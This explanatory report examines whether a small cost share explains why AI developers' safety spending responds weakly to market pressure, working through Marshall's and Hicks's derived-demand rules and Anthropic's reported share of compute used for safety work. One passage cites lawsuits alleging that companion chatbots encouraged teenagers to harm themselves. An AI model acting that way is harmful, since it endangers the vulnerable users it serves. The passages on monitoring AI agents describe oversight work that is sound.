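# Does a small cost share explain why AI developers' safety spending responds so little to the market?

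## The claim and the economic terms it uses

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay for safety work alongside chips, electricity and engineers. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, and study how more capable systems might do severe harm. Some observers think that these safety budgets respond very little to the market, so that although buyers may want safer products, developers spend roughly what they would have spent anyway. This empirical claim could be wrong. If it is right, one possible explanation from the economics of production is that safety is a small part of an AI developer's costs, so market pressure hardly changes spending on it.

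The strongest version of the claim rests on the premise that safety work takes a few percent of everything a developer spends. If safety work became 50% more expensive, the cost of the product would rise by a percent or two. Customers would barely notice, and managers would have little reason to economise on safety. They would have just as little reason to do more safety work if it became cheaper. The budget would then depend on the managers' convictions or a regulator's demands. The premise is at least plausible. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute (the processing time of its chips) in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). However, a share of research compute is not a share of total cost.

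Careful theory supports the reasoning about price, which is more than a century old, but it does not support extending that reasoning to "market pressure" in general. Many of the explanation's problems come from that extension.

### Marshall's plasterers

People want flour mills and ovens only because they help to make bread, which people want for its own sake. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), called the demand for such inputs derived demand. Whitaker (2018), in *Derived Demand*, finds the idea in earlier work by Cournot, Gossen and Menger, and credits Marshall with the term and with working out how elastic such demand is.

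Marshall's main example is a strike by plasterers. He holds fixed what buyers will pay for any given number of new houses and the terms on which builders can get every other input. With fewer plasterers at work, builders finish fewer houses. Buyers bid a little more for each one, while bricks and carpentry cost no more than before. This leaves builders a margin on each house, and those competing for the remaining plasterers will bid up wages until the margin is gone. The most anyone will pay for an input is therefore the price of the product minus the cost of its other inputs.

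Suppose a house sells for $300,000, of which $12,000, or 4%, pays for plastering. The strike cuts building by 3%, and buyers bid the price up by 2%, to $306,000. Everything else, including the builder's profit, still costs $288,000. That leaves $18,000 for plastering, up from $12,000, so a 3% shortage has raised plasterers' pay by 50%.

The same figures work in the other direction. If the plasterers simply obtain a 50% rise, the cost of a house goes up by 2%, buyers take 3% fewer houses, and builders need 3% less plastering. Marshall used the 50% rise himself, to make the point that it would add very little to the cost of a house and so "check demand but little". (He gave no figure for plastering's share; the 4% is only for illustration.)

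He listed four conditions under which a shortage of an input can raise its price a great deal:

1. The input is essential to the product, or nearly so, and has no good substitute at a moderate price.
2. Buyers will pay much more for the product rather than go without it.
3. The input accounts for only a small part of the product's cost.
4. A small drop in production makes the other inputs much cheaper. Bricklayers who cannot find other work, for instance, may accept lower pay, which leaves more for the plasterers.

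The condition about cost gives rise to Marshall's third rule, which this report calls the small-share rule. Under this rule, derived demand is less elastic when the input is a small part of the product's cost. Marshall thought the four conditions were independent of one another, but John Hicks later showed that the small-share rule holds only if consumers can switch to other products more easily than producers can switch to other inputs. *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson 1988) restates and explains this result.

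Marshall also qualified the analysis in ways that later users tend to leave out. He treated the strike as a short-run case, whereas he usually allowed time for supply to adjust. He added that demand curves are useful in practice only near the market's current equilibrium, and that this is even more true of derived demand. A result about a modest change in the price of plastering is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a tenfold increase.

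### Elasticity, cost share and substitution

Elasticity measures how strongly one thing responds to a change in another, with both changes in percentages. Marshall explained it in *Principles of Economics* with the price of tea. Demand is elastic if a cut from 16 pence to 15 pence a pound leads people to buy much more, and inelastic if they buy hardly any more.

The plasterers' case illustrates each term in the argument. The cost share of plastering (κ) is 4%. The product demand elasticity (η) is the percentage fall in sales when the product's price rises by 1%. A 2% rise in house prices cut house sales by 3%, so η is 1.5. The own-price elasticity of derived demand (λ) is the percentage fall in the quantity of an input used when its price rises by 1%. A 50% rise in wages cut the use of plasterers by 3%, so λ is 3 divided by 50, or 0.06, which is very low.

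The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily producers, here the builders, can replace one input with others when its relative price rises. If plasterers become more expensive, a builder might install factory-finished panels or hire people from outside the trade who can plaster tolerably well. If plastering becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, and builders then use 5% less of it relative to those inputs, σ is 0.5.

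In the worked example σ was zero, because every house needed the same amount of plastering. When proportions are fixed and other inputs are available at unchanged prices, λ is the cost share multiplied by the product demand elasticity, which here is 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06. If plastering had been 40% of the cost of a house, the same wage rise would have added 20% to that cost and reduced sales by about 30%, and λ would have been 0.6. This is the simplest form of the small-share rule, and it depends heavily on the assumption of fixed proportions, since builders who can easily replace plasterers have a reason to do so however small the plastering bill is.

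A small share can also make demand inelastic in a second way, which people often confuse with Marshall's. The British economist Hubert Henderson described it in *Supply and Demand* (1922), under the heading "The Importance of being Unimportant", using sewing cotton as his example. Clothing makers spend so little on thread that an ordinary change in its price does not make it worth working out how to use less. Marshall's mechanism depends instead on the buyers of the finished product, who see almost no change in its price. Henderson thought that a small share also explained why steel smelters, whose wages were a tiny part of the cost of steel, had generally done better than coal miners, whose wages were a large part of the cost of coal.

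Inattention seems a weaker argument for AI than for thread, because chips are scarce and a developer has to decide how many to give safety researchers. Marshall's mechanism applies more naturally, with access to a model as the product and safety work as one of the inputs.

### Two kinds of safety work

"Safety work" covers activities that differ in how much they matter to the buyer. Product safeguards are work that buyers notice or need, such as content filters, training for reliability and protections for minors. Frontier-risk research is work on severe harms from very capable models, and its benefits fall mostly on people other than the buyer.

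A bank that deploys a chatbot has its own reasons to want one that does not insult customers or invent legal advice. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product. Its clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful. The study covers 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, one was about building deliberately misaligned models to study them, and none dealt with the safety of many AI systems interacting.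 Delaney, Guest and Williams did not expect companies' incentives to do either of the last two kinds of work to grow much. They also cautioned that their count missed unpublished research.

The difference has the same economic cause as pollution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) goes further and describes competing AI firms as mostly putting off dealing with catastrophic risks until they arrive.

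The two kinds of work overlap, and customers' interest in product safeguards does not guarantee that companies will build all of them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may avoid research whose findings could hurt sales of a product they already sell. It cites lawsuits against Character.ai, a maker of companion chatbots, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In that case, the same feature may have both attracted users and endangered them.

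Marshall's small-share rule fits product safeguards much better than frontier-risk research. A house without plaster is hard to sell, but a developer could drop a project on, say, detecting deception in future models and still sell its current model the next day. To the extent that buyers neither notice nor need frontier-risk research, the demand for it is hardly derived demand in Marshall's sense. It may come instead from the convictions of founders and staff, from regulators, or from fear of what a disaster would do to the company.

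### What "market pressure" can mean

In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, a report for the news outlet Axios, Mills (2026) argues that the incentive for speed is far more lucrative than the push for safety. The report describes several pressures. Companies and investors are putting trillions of dollars into AI, money that developers must earn back. Rivals offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Some customers also think those models are safer. These are all market pressures in the everyday sense, but a growing market, a change in relative costs and a preference for safety affect a safety budget differently.

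The first case is a rise in the price of safety work, which might happen because salaries for safety researchers go up or chips become more expensive. For a developer, the price also includes more than what suppliers charge. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that splits its compute among capabilities research, safety research, and customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses, so its real price is whatever the lab gives up there. If customers start to pay more for the same chips, safety work becomes more expensive even though no supplier has raised a price. Marshall's rule addresses only the first of the three questions, how much less safety work the developer then does.

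A small cost share does not, however, weaken the response of safety spending to growth in the whole AI market. When people buy more houses, builders hire more plasterers at the same wage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. If a developer tripled all its spending and kept 2% of it for safety, the safety budget would triple too, with no change in the price of safety work or in anyone's tastes. Spending on an input with a 40% share would grow by the same percentage.

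Buyers may also come to care more about safety. Marshall's analysis of the strike excludes this kind of change because he assumes that the demand for houses stays the same. He warns in a footnote that the derived demand schedule "has no validity" unless the supply of the one input is the only thing disturbed. His closest parallel to a change in taste is an example about ale. Brewers can charge more for an ale that differs from others only in containing more hops, and the extra price represents the demand for hops. An AI buyer who will pay more for a more reliable model is like a drinker who will pay more for an ale with more hops.

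Other things being equal, a small cost share should make safety spending respond more to the market, because the smaller the share, the less it costs a developer to offer a safer product. If safety is 2% of a developer's costs, doubling safety spending adds 2% to those costs, and the change would be profitable if buyers would pay even 3% more for the safer product. A weak response to safety-minded buyers would therefore need some other cause. These buyers may be few, unable to tell a safer model from a less safe one, or unwilling to pay more.

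The three changes also come apart in a formal model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers firms that buy access to an AI model and can pay for extra safety training to reduce accidents. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and leaves catastrophic risks out. In the case where the firms do some of this training themselves, the amount of safety data behind each firm's system is

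k = (βbA / c)^(1/(1+β))

where c is the cost of a unit of safety data, b is the cost that accidents impose on the firm, A grows in proportion to the size of the market, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as the data accumulate. Set β to 1, so that doubling the data halves the accident cost. Doubling the price of data then cuts the amount by about 29%. Doubling either the size of the market or the cost of accidents raises it by about 41%. The cost of accidents, which includes lost reputation, is the model's nearest equivalent to buyers who care about safety, though only a rough one.

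### Quantity and spending

An elasticity of derived demand concerns quantities, such as hours of researchers' time, hours of chip use, or the number of tests run. Newspapers and company reports usually give budgets, which are quantities multiplied by prices, so a budget can rise while the quantity falls, or the reverse.

After the plasterers' 50% rise, builders used 3% less plastering and spent about 45% more on it (1.5 × 0.97 = 1.455). Henderson stated the general principle that when demand is inelastic, people spend more in total on a thing when its price is high than when it is low. Tsoy's formula gives the same result. With β at 1, and leaving aside any safety training that the model's provider has already done, doubling the price of safety data reduces the amount by 29% and raises spending on it by 41%. The formula contains no cost share. The weak response comes from diminishing returns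 to safety data, so finding that safety work is insensitive to its price would not show that a small share was the reason.

If the small-share rule applies to AI safety, a developer's safety budget should rise almost in step with the price of safety work, because the quantity it buys hardly falls. A developer that keeps its safety budget fixed in dollars buys about 1% less safety work when the price rises by 1%, which is an elasticity of one, not the low elasticity that the rule predicts. If chips and researchers became 50% more expensive in a year and the safety budget grew by 40%, the budget would pay for about 7% less work than the year before.

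## Stating the small-share rule correctly

If the price of safety work rose, a developer would keep buying almost as much of it only if there were no good substitute. Marshall built this condition into his mathematics by assuming that producers combine their inputs in fixed proportions, which makes the elasticity of substitution (σ) zero. Hicks dropped the assumption in 1932 and found that a small cost share can also make demand for an input more elastic.

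### Marshall's fixed proportions

Marshall knew that builders could find ways to do without plasterers, and wrote that substitution tempers the "tyranny" of one input over the others. But he left substitution out of his calculations. In his account of the strike, a shortage of plasterers causes a "proportionate check" to building, as it would if every house needed the same amount of plaster. His footnotes use the example of a knife, which always needs one blade and one handle. Michel Rivero (2005), in *Las cuatro reglas de Marshall de la demanda derivada*, reviews the debate that followed and finds the building example ambiguous about whether Marshall assumed fixed proportions, but the knife example fairly clear.

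Suppose the supply of handles falls by 1%. Cutlers make 1% fewer knives and buy 1% fewer blades. Buyers bid up the price of knives by 1/η percent. The price of blades falls by 1/e percent, where e is the supply elasticity of the other input (the percentage by which suppliers cut back when its price falls by 1%). Both changes leave more money for handles, and because handles are only a share κ of the cost of a knife, that money is a large addition to what they cost before. Their price rises by

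[1/η + (1 − κ)/e] / κ percent,

and the own-price elasticity of derived demand is 1 divided by that figure:

λ = κηe / [e + (1 − κ)η]

If handles are 10% of the cost, and η and e are both 2, the 1% shortage raises the price of handles by 9.5%, so λ is about 0.11. If handles are half the cost, their price rises by only 1.5% and λ is 0.67. λ always rises with the share and falls towards zero as the share does, so the small-share rule has no exceptions when proportions are fixed. If blades are available in any quantity at a fixed price, the formula simplifies to λ = κη, the version that applied to the plasterers.

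Marshall assured his readers that a fuller inquiry, in which proportions could vary, would lead to "substantially the same results". Economists accepted this for decades without checking it.

### Hicks's formula

Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, decided to check. He considered a competitive industry that makes one product from two inputs, a and b, with constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. Each input earns the value of what its last unit adds to production. To allow for changing proportions, he introduced the elasticity of substitution. His result was

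λ = [σ(η + e) + κe(η − σ)] / [η + e − κ(η − σ)]

The formula contains a term for each of Marshall's four conditions: σ for substitution between inputs, η for demand for the product, κ for the cost share and e for the supply of other inputs. When σ is zero, it reduces to Marshall's formula.

Hicks's derivation is hard to follow. Michel Rivero complains that its steps are not intuitive, and reports that the economist Martin Bronfenbrenner had the same difficulty. A shorter derivation starts from five relations between small percentage changes, written with Δ. The product is x, and the three prices are p_x, p_a and p_b.

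1. Competition keeps the product's price equal to its unit cost: Δp_x = κΔp_a + (1 − κ)Δp_b.
2. Buyers respond to that price: Δx = −ηΔp_x.
3. With constant returns, output grows by the weighted average growth of the inputs: Δx = κΔa + (1 − κ)Δb.
4. Suppliers of the other input respond to its price: Δb = eΔp_b.
5. Producers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change: Δa − Δb = −σ(Δp_a − Δp_b).

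The third and fifth relations together give Δx = Δb − κσ(Δp_a − Δp_b). The first two give Δx = −η[κΔp_a + (1 − κ)Δp_b]. Setting these equal, and using the fourth relation to replace Δb, leaves an equation in the two input prices alone:

Δp_b = −κ(η − σ)Δp_a / [η + e − κ(η − σ)]

The fourth and fifth relations also give Δa = (e + σ)Δp_b − σΔp_a. Substituting the expression for Δp_b, dividing by Δp_a and changing the sign gives Hicks's formula.

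The equation for Δp_b combines two opposing effects of a rise in the price of input a. The product costs more, so producers sell less of it and need less b. They also replace some a with b, so they need more b. The price of b falls if η is greater than σ, because the lost sales then outweigh the replacement, and rises if σ is greater than η.

### The simple case

The formula becomes much easier to read when producers can buy as much of the other input as they like at a fixed price. Divide the top and bottom of Hicks's formula by e, and let e become very large. The bottom approaches 1 and the top approaches σ + κ(η − σ), which gives

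λ = κη + (1 − κ)σ

The British economist R. G. D. Allen derived this version in 1938. It applies to a single firm that cannot influence the price of its other inputs. Hoffman (2009), in *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law*, adds that it applies to a competitive industry whose other inputs are not specialised to it, so that the industry can hire more of them without driving up their price. Labour economists use it so often that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call it "the fundamental law of factor demand".

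Each term describes one way in which a rise in an input's price reduces its use. The term κη is the scale effect. Each 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's price by κ percent, so buyers take less of the product. The term (1 − κ)σ is the substitution effect, the cut in the input that producers would make even if their sales stayed the same. In the plastering example, with a share of 4% and η at 1.5, the scale effect was 0.06 and there was no substitution. If producers had had a modest ability to do without plasterers, with σ at 0.5, the substitution effect would have been 0.48 and λ would have been 0.54, making demand for plasterers nine times as elastic.

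The smaller an input's share of cost, the less the buyers' response matters, because that response is weighted by the share. At a share of 4%, the buyers' response gets a weight of 4% and the producers' response gets 96%.

### Hicks's condition

The simple formula can also be written as λ = σ + κ(η − σ). A larger share raises λ if η is greater than σ, lowers it if η is less than σ, and makes no difference if they are equal. The same is true when the other input is not available at a fixed price. In the general formula, the effect on λ of a small increase in the share is

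(η − σ)(η + e)(e + σ) / [η + e − κ(η − σ)]²

Every part of this except η − σ is positive as long as e is positive. Hicks found that Marshall's other three conditions always worked in the direction Marshall had given, but that the direction of the cost-share condition depended on the values. Being unimportant helps an input, he wrote, "only when the consumer can substitute more easily than the entrepreneur". Some books call this rule "Marshall's third" and others call it "rule II", because Hicks listed it second, following a rearrangement by Arthur Pigou, Marshall's successor at Cambridge.

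The small-share rule requires that buyers can substitute away from the product more easily than producers can substitute away from the input. People often remember this backwards because Marshall's second condition is that buyers will pay almost anything for the product. Such buyers do make demand for the input less elastic, but they also remove the advantage of a small share. A small share protects an input by keeping the rise in the product's price small, which matters little if buyers would have accepted a large rise.

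The backwards version of the rule is wrong in both extreme cases. If producers cannot substitute at all, λ is κη, so an input with a smaller share faces less elastic demand and the rule holds. If people buy the same amount of the product at any price, λ is (1 − κ)σ, so an input with a smaller share faces more elastic demand and the rule fails.

Hicks thought that the usual illustrations met his condition, since demand for the product was fairly elastic and substitution was difficult. But he pointed out that where technical change was easy and buyers were unresponsive to price, an input's suppliers might gain more from restricting supply if the input played a large part in production. He added that when the elasticity of demand for the product (η) was only slightly greater than the elasticity of substitution (σ), the rule held but hardly mattered.

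### What the formula gives in numbers

The table uses the simple formula for four pairs of values. The last column shows what λ approaches as the share becomes very small.

| Product demand (η) and substitution (σ) | λ at a 1% share | λ at a 6% share | λ at a 30% share | λ as the share approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2, σ = 0.2 | 0.218 | 0.308 | 0.740 | 0.2 |
| η = 2, σ = 1.8 | 1.802 | 1.812 | 1.860 | 1.8 |
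| η = 1, σ = 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| η = 0.2, σ = 2 | 1.982 | 1.892 | 1.460 | 2 |

With η at 2 and σ at 0.2, the input behaves as Marshall described. A 10% rise in its price reduces its use by about 3% at a 6% share and by about 7% at a 30% share. With the values swapped, so that η is 0.2 and σ is 2, the same price rise reduces its use by about 19% at the smaller share and by about 15% at the larger one. Demand for an input that producers can easily replace is sensitive to price, and a small share makes it slightly more sensitive.

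The pair with η at 2 and σ at 1.8 matters most for an argument about AI safety. It satisfies Hicks's condition, so the small-share rule is true, and demand is less elastic at a 1% share than at 30%. Yet demand is elastic at every share in the table, because substitution is easy. Hicks's condition is enough to show that a smaller share makes demand less elastic, but not that demand for a small input is inelastic, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

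As the share shrinks, λ approaches σ. This also holds in Hicks's general formula, which reduces to σ(η + e)/(η + e) = σ when κ is zero. A small share therefore makes demand inelastic only if substitution is also hard. With a 6% share and η = 2, λ is below 1 only if σ is below about 0.94.

Errors in the two elasticities also have very different effects on λ. At a 6% share, λ rises by only 0.12 if η is 4 rather than 2, but by 0.75 if σ is 1 rather than 0.2. So if a researcher has shown only that safety work is a small share of an AI developer's costs, λ still depends mostly on how easily the developer can replace that work, for which there is much less evidence.

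λ is still lower at the smaller share when the supply of other inputs is limited. With η at 2 and σ at 0.2, reducing e from infinity to 1 lowers λ from 0.308 to 0.245 at a 6% cost share and from 0.740 to 0.463 at 30%. The fall is smaller at the 6% share because an input with a small cost share has little effect on demand for the other inputs.

### Time, market power and more inputs

Both elasticities depend on how long people have to adjust. Hicks described three ways in which an economy replaces one input with another after prices change. People buy more of the goods that use little of the expensive input, producers adopt known methods that were not worthwhile before, and inventors look for new methods that use less of it. The last two take time. During a strike of a few weeks, builders can do little about a lack of plasterers, but over ten years they might stop designing houses that need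 much plaster. Buyers also have more choices over ten years, so Hicks's condition can hold over one period and fail over another, depending on whether η or σ grows faster.

In his list, Hicks counts buyers' shifts between goods as substitution because he was considering the whole economy. For a single product, those shifts belong in η. An economy-wide estimate of σ therefore combines two effects that the small-share rule separates, so using it in the formula for one industry would be a mistake.

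The formula also assumes competition, but the leading AI developers have some power over their prices. Michel Rivero argues that market power does not change the nature of the rules. For a monopolist, he replaces the elasticity of demand with the elasticity of marginal revenue (the extra income from selling one more unit). The second elasticity is usually lower, but the two are equal if η does not vary with the price, because the monopolist then raises its price in proportion to its costs. In that case the simple formula still works, provided that κ is the input's share of cost, not revenue. These shares could differ considerably for a developer with a large profit margin.

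Assuming only two inputs is a more serious simplification. To keep output the same, a producer who uses less of one must use more of the other, so the two have to be substitutes. With three or more inputs, some can be complements, which producers use more or less of together. Michel Rivero reports that the rules still hold with more inputs, as Ryuzo Sato and Tetsunori Koizumi worked out in 1970, but there are more of them. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own elasticity of substitution. A single σ for safety work is then an average of its elasticities with chips, engineers, data and everything else that might replace it.

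### Why a small input is easier to cut

Hicks proved his exception with algebra but did not explain it well, and economists argued about it for more than seventy years. They had trouble seeing why the substitution effect, (1 − κ)σ, should be larger for an input with a small share if σ is the same.

σ describes the ratio of one input to another, whereas λ describes the quantity of one of them. In Hoffman's example, labour accounts for 80% of costs in one technology and 20% in another, and both have a σ of 1. If wages rise by 10% and output stays the same, firms raise the ratio of capital to labour by 10% in either case. Where labour is 80% of costs, they use about 2% less labour and 8% more capital. Where it is 20%, they use about 7% less labour and 2% more capital.

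The difference arises because firms must keep up production when they cut labour. Firms that rely mostly on labour cannot cut it by much, because replacing even a little of it takes a large percentage increase in capital. Firms that use little labour already have plenty of capital, so they can cut labour sharply and make up the loss with a slight increase in capital. The same is true of any input with a small share, if the other inputs can do its work.

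Hoffman wrote his article after graduate students asked for an explanation he could not give, despite having taught labour economics for nearly three decades. Many textbooks cited an account by George Stigler, but Hoffman concluded that it described a rather different situation from the one in the rule. The rule compares inputs with different cost shares but the same σ, and it is easy to make a comparison that changes both. For example, plasterers born in March account for a far smaller share of the cost of a house than plasterers in general, and demand for them is far more elastic because any other plasterer can replace them. The narrower definition has raised σ, so demand would be more elastic even if Hicks's exception did not exist.

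The same problem could affect a study of AI safety. One vendor's content filter makes up a smaller share of a developer's costs than content filtering as a whole, and is much easier to replace. Finding that developers readily switch vendors would not show that they are willing to go without filters.

A 1961 exchange in *Oxford Economic Papers* had left the matter unsettled. Bronfenbrenner showed that Allen's formula was a special case of Hicks's, and that the various authors had derived the same rule in different ways. Hicks and the Cambridge economist Dennis Robertson each added a comment. According to Hoffman, Bronfenbrenner showed that neither had explained the exception correctly. The dispute was about the reason for the result and left the formula unchanged. In 1988, Peirson still called the debate "very confused" and set out to clarify it.

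Part of the confusion came from using σ for different quantities. Michel Rivero reports that Allen, unlike Hicks, found no paradox in a version of the formula with an "own" elasticity of substitution, which is always negative. In that version, λ = κ(η − σ_own), so λ seems to rise with the share in every case. With two inputs, however, σ_own is −σ(1 − κ)/κ, which changes with the share. Substituting this expression gives λ = κη + (1 − κ)σ again, along with Hicks's condition. The paradox disappeared only because the calculation held σ_own constant.

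### Shares that change

A deeper objection to all these comparisons was that a cost share results from prices, technology and producers' decisions, so nobody can change it directly. We can't say how demand would differ if plastering were 40% of the cost of a house without knowing what made it 40%. Michel Rivero names Maurice (1975), in *On the importance of being unimportant*, as the essential reference on this problem, and explains that it is one of method, because Hicks had differentiated λ with respect to the share although the model determines both.

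Pemberton (1989), in *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand*, argued that once cost shares depend on firms' decisions, the four rules apply only in special circumstances, even with Hicks's amendment. His example is Cobb–Douglas technology, in which σ is 1 and each input keeps the same share of cost whatever happens to prices. He derived more general rules for the normal case and gave numerical examples in which the standard ones produce wrong answers.

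Chirinko and Mallick worked out a correction for a widely used type of technology, in which σ is constant but shares can change. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, replace the fixed share κ with

μ = φ^σ × (p_a / p_x)^(1 − σ)

where φ describes how heavily the technology relies on the input. For the case in which other inputs are available at a fixed price, this gives λ = σ + (η − σ)μ. The expression looks like the simple formula because μ is still the cost share. What has changed is that the share now depends on σ and on prices.

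This means that Marshall's first rule, that demand for an input is more elastic when substitutes are easier to find, does not always hold. Suppose η is 5, φ is 0.3 and the input's price equals the product's. If σ is 0.5, the input's share is 55% and λ is 2.96. If σ is 1, the share is 30% and λ is 2.20. Easier substitution makes demand for the input less elastic here because it reduces the input's share, and buyers of the product are very responsive to price. The published version, *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2011), concludes that the first rule is no longer generally valid.

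The small-share rule still holds after the correction, subject to Hicks's condition. As long as η and σ stay the same, λ rises with the share if η is greater than σ and falls if η is less than σ. Pemberton's verdict on the rules as a group therefore seems too harsh for this one, at least with this type of technology. Chirinko and Mallick also point out that Hicks treated the share as constant only towards the end of his derivation, so the rest of his calculation is still valid. With a measured share, his formula gives the right answer for a small change in price.

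A large change in an input's price also changes its cost share. Consider an input with a 6% share, with η at 2 and σ at 0.2. If its price doubles and other inputs cost the same as before, its share rises to 10% and λ rises from 0.31 to 0.38. If its price increases tenfold, its share becomes 29% and λ becomes 0.72. When an input is hard to replace, producers keep buying it as its price rises, until it is no longer a small part of their costs. The protection that Marshall described therefore weakens as the input's suppliers raise their price. If σ is above 1, the input's share falls as its price rises, because producers replace so much of it.

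### Uses and tests of the rule

Economists have mostly used the formula rather than tested it. Daniel Hamermesh, in his 1993 book *Labor Demand*, used it to assess other researchers' estimates of how employment responds to wages. In 2014 Steve Parsons used it to evaluate an estimate of demand for toll-free telephone numbers, which businesses buy as an input. *Hicks-Marshall Conditions and Defining Antitrust Markets for Intermediate Goods* (2015) uses the four conditions to help decide which inputs compete with one another when firms propose a merger. Because these applications rely on the formula to judge other evidence, they are not evidence for it.

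Milton Friedman applied Marshall's rules to the oil price of the 1970s. As Michel Rivero recounts, he argued that producing countries could keep the price high because industry had no ready substitute for oil and because oil was a small part of most industrial costs. He needed both reasons, because the small share would have helped the producers little if factories could have switched quickly to coal. But we can't tell from one episode how much each reason contributed. Nor can we tell from Henderson's comparison of steel smelters with coal miners, because the two groups differed in many ways besides their share of costs.

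An estimate of λ alone also can't show whether the small-share rule holds. Course slides by Neri (2025), in *Labor & Personnel Economics*, derive an elasticity of labour demand of about 1 from the way employment and wages varied with rates of mobilization. If labour was 70% of costs, a λ of 1.0 could come from an η of 1.3 and a σ of 0.3, or from an η of 0.7 and a σ of 1.7. The rule holds with the first pair of values and works in reverse with the second. The slides then list the rule without any condition, as many courses do.

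A proper test would need estimates of η and σ for a range of industries, and a separate measurement of λ in each, because calculating λ from η, σ and the cost share assumes the rule is true. If other inputs are available at fixed prices, λ should rise with the cost share in industries where η is above σ, and fall where η is below σ. The estimates of σ would also have to be precise. With η at 2 and σ at 0.2, moving from a 6% share to a 30% share adds 0.43 to λ. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.66 at the 6% share would add the same amount, and published estimates of σ for a single input can easily differ by that much. If the results did not fit the rule, the reason might only be that the industries were not competitive or had not finished adjusting to the price change.

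## Measuring how much of a developer's costs goes to safety

Anthropic's figure of about 6% is a share of research compute alone. Using it in Hicks's formula requires converting it into a share of total cost. The result depends on what counts as safety work and whether lost sales count as a cost.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published the figure on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Its report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic says it tracks compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help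 monitor the speed of AI development*).

The compute figure covers July 13–20. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it excludes research that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, separate models that check for misuse. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model does, so a share of compute does not measure overall effort.

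A single week could also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety research uses 6 of 100 units of compute in an ordinary week. If a new training run adds 50 units, the safety share drops to 4%, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed. Gan points out that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, because Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and assesses them "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

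### From research compute to total cost

Research compute made up less than half of Anthropic's spending in 2025. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column of the table shows what share of total costs 6% of research compute would be. The 6% is Anthropic's figure, and applying it to the other two companies only illustrates how the share changes when it is measured against total costs instead of research compute.

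| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other | 6% of research compute, as a share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% with other costs | – | 2.5% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% | 3.5% |

For Anthropic, the calculation takes 6% of $4.1 billion in research compute, which is $246 million, and divides it by total costs of $9.7 billion to get 2.5%. This assumes that the 6% share from July 2026 also applied in 2025. The same $246 million is 3.6% of Anthropic's spending on compute and 5.5% of its revenue, so 2.5% and 5.5% can both describe the same spending. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% used a different base, the compute it had secured by then.

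Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative because they come from second-hand reports of the company's accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, allows a rough check. Gan calculates from its figures that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown implies 40%, which is close.

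More recent figures give a similar share. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) cites revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. If 70% of the compute spending went to research, 6% of that is about $420 million, or 2.8% of costs. The 70% is an assumption. Gan calculates that at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to everything except paying customers, but this includes free users and internal use as well as research.

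These conversions cover only the chips used for safety research, not the researchers' pay or the safeguards that run while people and AI agents use the models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. Checks on that scale use compute even without new safety research, and their cost grows as the models are used more.

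A hypothetical developer gives some idea of how large the missing costs might be. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for audited disclosures, illustrates its method with a developer that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for research with hardly any effect on capabilities, and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The research with hardly any effect on capabilities takes about 6% of the developer's research compute, which is similar to Anthropic's figure. If real developers resemble this one, classifiers take as much compute as safety research.

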